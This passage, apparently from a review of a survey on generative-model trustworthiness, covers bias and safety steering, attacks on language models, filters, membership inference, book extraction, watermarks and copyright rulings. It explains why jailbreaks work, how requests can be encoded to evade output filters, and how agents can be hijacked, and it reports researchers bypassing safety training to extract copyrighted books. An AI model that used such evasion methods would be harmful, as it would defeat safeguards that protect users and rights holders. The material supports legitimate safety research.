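where $N_k$ of the $N$ pictures show group $k$ and there are $C$ groups. Zero is perfect balance, and an 84–16 split between two genders gives 0.68. They compared their method with UCE, which edits the model's parameters separately for each profession:

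| Prompts | Stable Diffusion | UCE | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" added | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" added | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

UCE did slightly better on race with the plain prompts. Its edits worked less well on prompts for a "successful" doctor, a word that pushes the model towards men. Li and colleagues learned their vectors from the word "person" alone, and these still worked. One weakness is that the evaluation used CLIP, which has biases of its own, to classify which group each picture showed.

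For safety, the team learned an "anti-sexual" and an "anti-violence" vector. This worked better than learning the unwanted concept and subtracting it. Vectors for vaguer ideas such as hate also made the pictures safer, but at a greater cost in quality, so the final version left them out. The test used 4,703 prompts from real users, with five pictures for each. The table gives the share that at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate:

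| Model | Alone | With the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 41% | 27% |
| ESD (concept removal) | 32% | 27% |
| SLD (steering by text) | 20% | 16% |

SLD, an earlier method that steers away from a written list of unsafe concepts, did better alone than the vectors. It also lowered image quality more. A standard measure of distance from real photographs rose from 14.1 to 19.4 with SLD and to 16.0 with the vectors. The figure for ESD is harder to interpret because its developers had trained this version to remove nudity, while the prompts covered seven kinds of harm. On sexual content alone, ESD let through 18% and the vectors 22%.

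Even with the best combination, about one in six images was inappropriate. The method also depends on the middle layer of a U-Net, but Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer instead.

### Attacks and defences

Under harmful instructions, Gu groups four attacks on language models:

| Attack | Aim | When the attacker acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Override the instructions an application gives the model | During use |
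| Prompt extraction | Learn the developer's hidden instructions | During use |
| Jailbreak | Obtain content the model has learned to refuse | During use |
| Backdoor | Make a secret trigger produce a chosen output | During training or fine-tuning |

For image models, he discusses adversarial attacks instead of prompt injection. These are small changes to a prompt or picture that mislead the model. Some of them protect people, as when a photographer adds faint noise to a picture so that a diffusion model fails to edit it properly. Other researchers have found ways to remove such noise.

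Gu cites two explanations of why jailbreaks work. A model learns both to be helpful and to refuse, and a request can make these two aims conflict. Refusal training also covers a narrower range of inputs than the main training run, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

Defences can act before, during or after the model's response. A developer can add a reminder to behave responsibly, rewrite a suspicious prompt, or train the model on known attacks. A detector can reject prompts that are statistically unlike normal language, which catches gibberish but misses fluent attacks. The same model or another one can check the answer for harm. Backdoors need a different defence because they are already in the model. Developers look for poisoned examples in the training data, which is harder for generative models than for classifiers because the data has no fixed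 labels to check.

### Latent Guard

Gu also worked on *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), a filter for text-to-image prompts designed to improve on lists of banned words. Such lists take little compute, but a user can get around them with a synonym. *Latent Guard* keeps the list but checks prompts against it by meaning instead of spelling.

To train the filter, the researchers had a language model write an unsafe prompt for each banned concept, then a harmless version of that prompt. For "murder", the pair was "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed, turns the concept and the prompts into embeddings. A small added network uses attention to pick out the words in a prompt that relate to the concept. Training moves the unsafe prompt's embedding towards the concept's embedding and the harmless prompt's embedding away from it. The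 filter blocks a prompt if its cosine distance to any concept on the list falls below a threshold. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining.

Without the harmless counterparts, a score for distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones containing synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, where random guessing would score 0.5.

Liu and colleagues trained the filter on 578 concepts and tested it on 145 others, with these accuracies:

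| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Half the prompts were safe, so a filter that lets everything through scores 50%. Latent Guard was the most consistent, but a list of banned words worked better when the prompt named the concept, and the language model was better on adversarial wording. The language model had only seven billion parameters and no safety training, so a current model would perform better. Latent Guard's clearest advantage was speed. It took about 1 millisecond per prompt, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model.

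The filter's accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1% on two sets of prompts from other researchers, after the team had adjusted the threshold for each set. With half the concepts removed from the list, accuracy on the first set dropped to 60.0%, so the filter still depends on people choosing the right concepts. It also cannot help much when the prompt contains nothing objectionable. Li and colleagues give the example of "a gorgeous woman", which can lead Stable Diffusion to produce a nude picture. Steering or a check of the finished image can deal with that case.

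### The limits of output filters

Checking the answer instead of the prompt also has a limit. Gu cites a 2023 argument by Glukhov and colleagues that no filter can reliably censor a language model's output by meaning. A capable model can follow instructions about the form of its answer, so a user may be able to request text whose meaning is not apparent to the filter and then decode it. A filter that blocked everything it could not interpret would also block a lot of legitimate code and data.

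Gu calls the question an open debate. The argument rules out a perfect filter for a model that can write anything, but not for a system that chooses from a fixed set of approved answers. An imperfect filter can still stop careless users and make attacks harder.

Measuring how well refusals hold is difficult for a related reason. Most tests use a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can change approach after each refusal. The 2026 version of *Who is Responsible?* grades 20 safety benchmarks from zero to two on how realistically they represent malicious users. Only Rainbow Teaming and ALERT get a two, and 11 get zero, including MM-SafetyBench, which Gu co-wrote. A high refusal rate on most of these tests is therefore weak evidence that refusals would hold against a determined attacker.

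### Problems with the five categories

Several topics fit more than one of Gu's requirements. He lists personal data from the training set as a type of toxic output, then covers it again under leakage. Falsehoods appear under both truthfulness and toxicity. His conclusion renames the five requirements truthfulness, impartiality, safety, data privacy and copyright clarity, but "impartiality" doesn't cover all toxic content, since a violent picture can be impartial.

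Of the categories, "harmful instructions" describes its contents least well. Prompt extraction is closer to a leak, since it exposes a developer's secret. An innocent request can set off a backdoor if it happens to contain the trigger. All four attacks involve an adversary, so "attacks" would be a more accurate heading.

Separating this category from toxicity is still useful in practice, even though both can result in the same image. If ordinary prompts produce violent images, the developer needs to change the model's default behaviour, but if only elaborate prompts do, the developer needs to find out how attackers get past the safeguards. Gu defends the scheme on the grounds that it follows the problems academia and industry have worked on most. That makes it a reasonable guide to the research of 2024, but it may leave out risks that few people have studied.

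*On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also covers text and images but uses four headings: privacy, security, fairness and responsibility. Security includes adversarial and backdoor attacks, and is a better heading for them than harmful instructions. Responsibility covers telling AI content from human work, tracing it to a model and verifying it. Gu's scheme is clearer on truthfulness, which has no heading in Fan and colleagues' paper, although their introduction mentions invented legal cases.

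The 2026 version of *Who is Responsible?* documents its search, which began with 5,313 records. The number of studies remaining is given as 142 in the methods section but 232 in the abstract. The review's five themes are safety and benchmarking; fairness, bias and governance; explainability and transparency; privacy and security; and applications. These mix risks with research activities and sectors, so they overlap at least as much as Gu's categories. But they include explainability, which Gu omits from his five requirements even though he raises it as a concern in healthcare and finance.

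### Agents

An agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Gu touches on agents in his discussion of artificial general intelligence, where he warns that an attacker could manipulate how a system divides a task.

*Who is Responsible?* lists four ways agents fail. In recursive hallucination, which extends a problem Gu covers, an agent treats its own false statement as a fact and plans the next step around it. Even a low error rate matters, because if each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Plan hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent's goal partway through, is similar to prompt injection.

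The other two fit Gu's five requirements less well. An agent may expose a password or access key while using a tool. A rule against leaking training data does not cover this, because the password or key was never in that data. An agent may also misuse a tool, for example by making an unauthorised payment, without producing false or offensive text. Of the 20 benchmarks in the same review, four get partial credit for testing whole-system failures like these, and none gets full credit.

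## Training-data leakage, identifiable content and copyright

### Membership inference

Gu's fourth requirement is that a model should not leak its training data, and he discusses two kinds of attack. Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular item was in the training data. Extraction gets the model to reproduce the item. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

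Membership inference relies on models fitting the items they trained on better than other items. In the simplest version, the loss test, the attacker averages the loss that training minimises over the tokens of a text $x$ and classifies the text as training data if the average, $\ell_\theta(x)$, is below a threshold. With a diffusion model, the attacker instead uses the model's error in estimating the noise. Intermediate amounts of noise reveal the most about membership, according to a study that Gu cites.

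The loss test raises many false alarms because, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out, some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard software licence has a low loss whether or not that copy was in the training data, while a strange poem may have a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

A reference model that never trained on the item helps to correct for this. The attacker computes $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)-\ell_\theta(x)$, which is large only if the target model predicts the text better than the reference model does. The licence now scores close to zero. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, goes further and trains many reference models, some with the item and some without. It then compares how probable the target's loss is under each group:

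$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p\big(\ell_\theta(x)\mid x\text{ in the training data}\big)}{p\big(\ell_\theta(x)\mid x\text{ not in the training data}\big)}.$$

LiRA is one of the strongest attacks, but training even one large language model is expensive, let alone a hundred.

False alarms matter because members are usually rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are members, and an attack correctly flags 60% of the members but also flags 40% of the non-members. It flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only about 1.5% of flagged documents are members, compared with 1% of documents picked at random. If the attack flagged only 0.1% of non-members, about 86% of flagged documents would be members.

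Researchers therefore report how many members an attack catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. They also report the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

### Tests on language models

Several early tests made membership inference look much easier than it is. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite a simple classifier that used only the words in each article, without any access to the model. It identified 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, far better than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. Gu had warned of the same mistake in tests on image models.

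Wang and colleagues avoided it by testing models saved partway through training. They counted documents the model had already processed as members and later ones as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups did not otherwise differ. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks, none of which trains reference models, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters to test LiRA, a strong membership inference attack. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

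Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, after replacing some passages with new documents. They chose each new document by coin flip from a pair of similar ones. The officially released model had trained on the same data apart from the replaced passages, so it was an almost ideal reference, better than any real attacker would have.

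Even so, for documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767 and the basic comparison caught only 3.8% of members at 1% false alarms. The share of flagged documents that really were members depended on how common members were:

| Members among the candidates | Correct flags |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

The attack worked better on some sources and on repeated documents. With a separate threshold for each source, it identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, compared with 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The detection rate for arXiv papers rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though these are rough figures from about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.

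Evidence about a collection is much stronger than evidence about one document. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group. A publisher investigating the use of its archive therefore has better prospects than someone who wrote a single article, but it needs comparable documents that the developer did not use. Inserting an arXiv paper into the training data raised its average log-probability per token by 0.023 more than that of its partner, which was left out. The partners still gained 0.042, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Without matched documents, a publisher could easily mistake the effect of training on similar texts for evidence that its own articles were used.

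### Extraction and memorised books

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate candidate texts and used membership inference to pick out those that probably came from the training data. They recovered many passages word for word. In 2023, a similar method recovered over a thousand training images from diffusion models. Gu cites both results and calls extracting training data a more severe threat than membership inference, since it can reveal passwords or social security numbers.

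A model that resists membership inference may still be vulnerable to extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two, which suggests that they measure different aspects of memorisation, so a developer needs to test for both.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the other 50:

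$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p_\theta(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

This product is usually tiny. Even if each of 50 tokens had a probability of 90%, it would be only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they tried books published after the models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

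Most models had not memorised most books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
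| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the books came from. An average therefore doesn't show how much of a particular book a model has memorised.

Commercial chatbots' safeguards against reproducing books do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They had to bypass the safety training of Claude and GPT-4.1, but an ordinary request was enough for Gemini and Grok. These are the best results from different settings, so they do not show how the models rank. Most of the experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered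 10% or less. All four models have since had successors.

### Reducing memorisation

Removing duplicates from the training data is the simplest defence, and the effect of repeated copies on OLMo 2 shows why it helps. But it is incomplete, because models memorise some items that occur only once, as Gu notes, and a search for identical documents will miss a famous passage that thousands of web pages quote. Other ways of cleaning the data, such as replacing names, make it less useful.

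Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one item, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. For every set $S$ of possible trained models, the procedure must satisfy

$$P[\mathcal{M}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal{M}(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one item hardly changes the result, which limits every possible membership test. If $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most $e\times 1\%$, or about 2.7%, of members. To guarantee this, the training software limits how much each item can change the parameters and adds random noise to the updates.

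The noise also makes the model worse. In 2024 Gu judged the method unsuitable for large language models because it lengthens training and lowers quality, and he reports that it significantly harms the images from diffusion models. As a compromise, developers can train normally on public data and then briefly on private data with differential privacy. This protects the hospital's patients, but not novelists whose books are in the public data. Developers still need to remove duplicates, because copies weaken the guarantee. With eight copies of an item, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ becomes $e^{8\varepsilon}$.

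An output check compares the model's answer with protected or private text before the user sees it. This requires no retraining but, like steering, does not protect an open model. A filter for exact copies also misses slightly altered ones, and Gu cites an argument that exact copying is therefore too narrow a definition of memorisation.

### Text watermarks

Gu's fifth requirement is that people should be able to identify a model's output later. For text, he illustrates a 2023 watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model can still choose a red token, and usually will if it is the only sensible one, as with "States" after "United".

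Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green and the expected share is $\gamma$, the detector calculates

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The numerator is the number of extra green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With 140 green tokens out of 200 and $\gamma=0.5$, the score is $40/\sqrt{50}$, or about 5.7. Unwatermarked text would score this high roughly once in 100 million cases. With 14 green tokens out of 20, the share is the same but $z$ is only 1.8, a score that unwatermarked text would reach about 6% of the time. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, so the detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

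Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because the new words are green only by chance. If a rewrite leaves half of the pattern in the 200-token example intact, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 120 and $z$ falls to 2.8. A university could lower its threshold to catch this text, but it would then wrongly flag about 25 of every 10,000 unwatermarked essays.

If a separate program adds a watermark to an image after generation, a user of an open model can skip that step. Gu describes methods that build the watermark into the model instead, either through the initial noise or by fine-tuning the decoder that produces the final image.

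### Marking laws and deployed watermarks

Gu writes that a US executive order of October 2023 mandated clear labelling. This overstates the order, which mainly required government departments to develop standards and guidance. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave systems already on the market another four months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), which ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

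Companies that use AI to make content also have a duty to label material that looks authentic but is not, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying.

Anthropic has said that future Claude models will watermark their text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that, according to the company, the watermark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality and cannot be traced to a person or conversation. Gu hopes attribution will help hold users responsible for misuse, but this watermark could help show only that Claude was involved in writing a text, not who used it. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the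 EU code, told a reporter that quality suffers only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens.

There is little public evidence on how often detectors find deployed watermarks, particularly after someone has edited the text. Ball argues that most people who receive marked content cannot use the detectors, so a provider can comply with the law even if its readers learn nothing from the watermark.

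### Detection without a watermark

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on traces the model leaves unintentionally. Some detectors are classifiers trained on human and AI text. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the text is, or how much its probability changes after small edits. Gu reports that these detectors do poorly on short texts, that paraphrasing defeats many of them, and that methods developed for GPT-2 already worked poorly on GPT-3.

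Gu also cites evidence that AI-text detectors are biased against people who write in English as a second language. A likely reason is that these writers use more common words and simpler sentences, which makes their text easier to predict. A detector's score is weak evidence that a student cheated. The loss test has much the same flaw, since it wrongly flags easily predicted text as text the model has seen.

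Detectors trained on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image model, do badly on diffusion images until developers retrain them. Detectors trained on diffusion images do better on GAN images, perhaps because diffusion images contain fewer obvious artefacts, so the detector has to learn subtler ones.

### Model and data attribution

Model attribution tries to identify which model generated an item. One method for images has each candidate model reconstruct the picture and assumes the true source will do it best. This normally requires access to the models' parameters. Another method trains a classifier to recognise each model's characteristic traces, but the classifier needs retraining whenever a new model appears.

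Gu and four colleagues addressed this problem in *Which Model Generated This Image?*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024. Their method needs only a few images from the model in question and does not depend on that model's design. This makes it more practical for commercial systems, whose parameters are usually secret.

Data attribution looks for the training items that most influenced an output. The direct way to measure the influence of an item $z$ on an output $x$ is to train the model again without it and compare the losses:

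$$I(z,x)=\ell_{\theta(D\setminus z)}(x)-\ell_{\theta(D)}(x).$$

A positive value means that training on $z$ made $x$ easier to produce. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every image in its training data, so researchers use approximations. Gu reports that influence functions, which estimate the effect with calculus, do not scale to large models and are unreliable for deep networks. Another method, which takes less computation, retrieves the training images that most resemble the output, but an image can resemble the output without having influenced it. For example, a generated picture of the Eiffel Tower will resemble thousands of photographs, and removing any one of them would probably change nothing.

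### Copyright

Gu introduces copyright under identifiable content and presents watermarks and model attribution as ways to deal with it. These can help establish where a work came from, but not whether it copies someone else's. A song with a perfect watermark can still infringe copyright. In the section on extracting images, Gu writes that reproducing training data threatens copyright protection, so the question of copying belongs under leakage.

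Memorisation has been a deciding issue in recent court cases. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the reproduced text and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

GEMA won again in July 2026, when a Munich court prohibited the music generator Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported that Suno must also pay damages. The court found infringement in the training, in the model's memorisation of the songs, in offering the model to the public and in its outputs. It compared the model to a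 JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some information but still contains a copy, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance.

The Freelance points out that this contradicts a British ruling on whether a model contains copies of its training data, made in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Part of Getty's case also failed because the acts in question took place outside the UK. The results from Cooper and colleagues suggest that the answer can vary from work to work within one model, because Llama 3.1 70B contains almost all of one novel and almost none of another.

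This also matters in the United States, where two courts have held that training a language model can be fair use, within limits, but both noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. One plaintiff was Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make it harder for authors to sue as a group, but that the results for *Harry Potter* weaken the companies' claim that models do not copy particular works.

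If courts treat the model itself as a copy, stopping it from reproducing a book will not be enough, because the book remains in its parameters. Cooper and colleagues point out that copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model.
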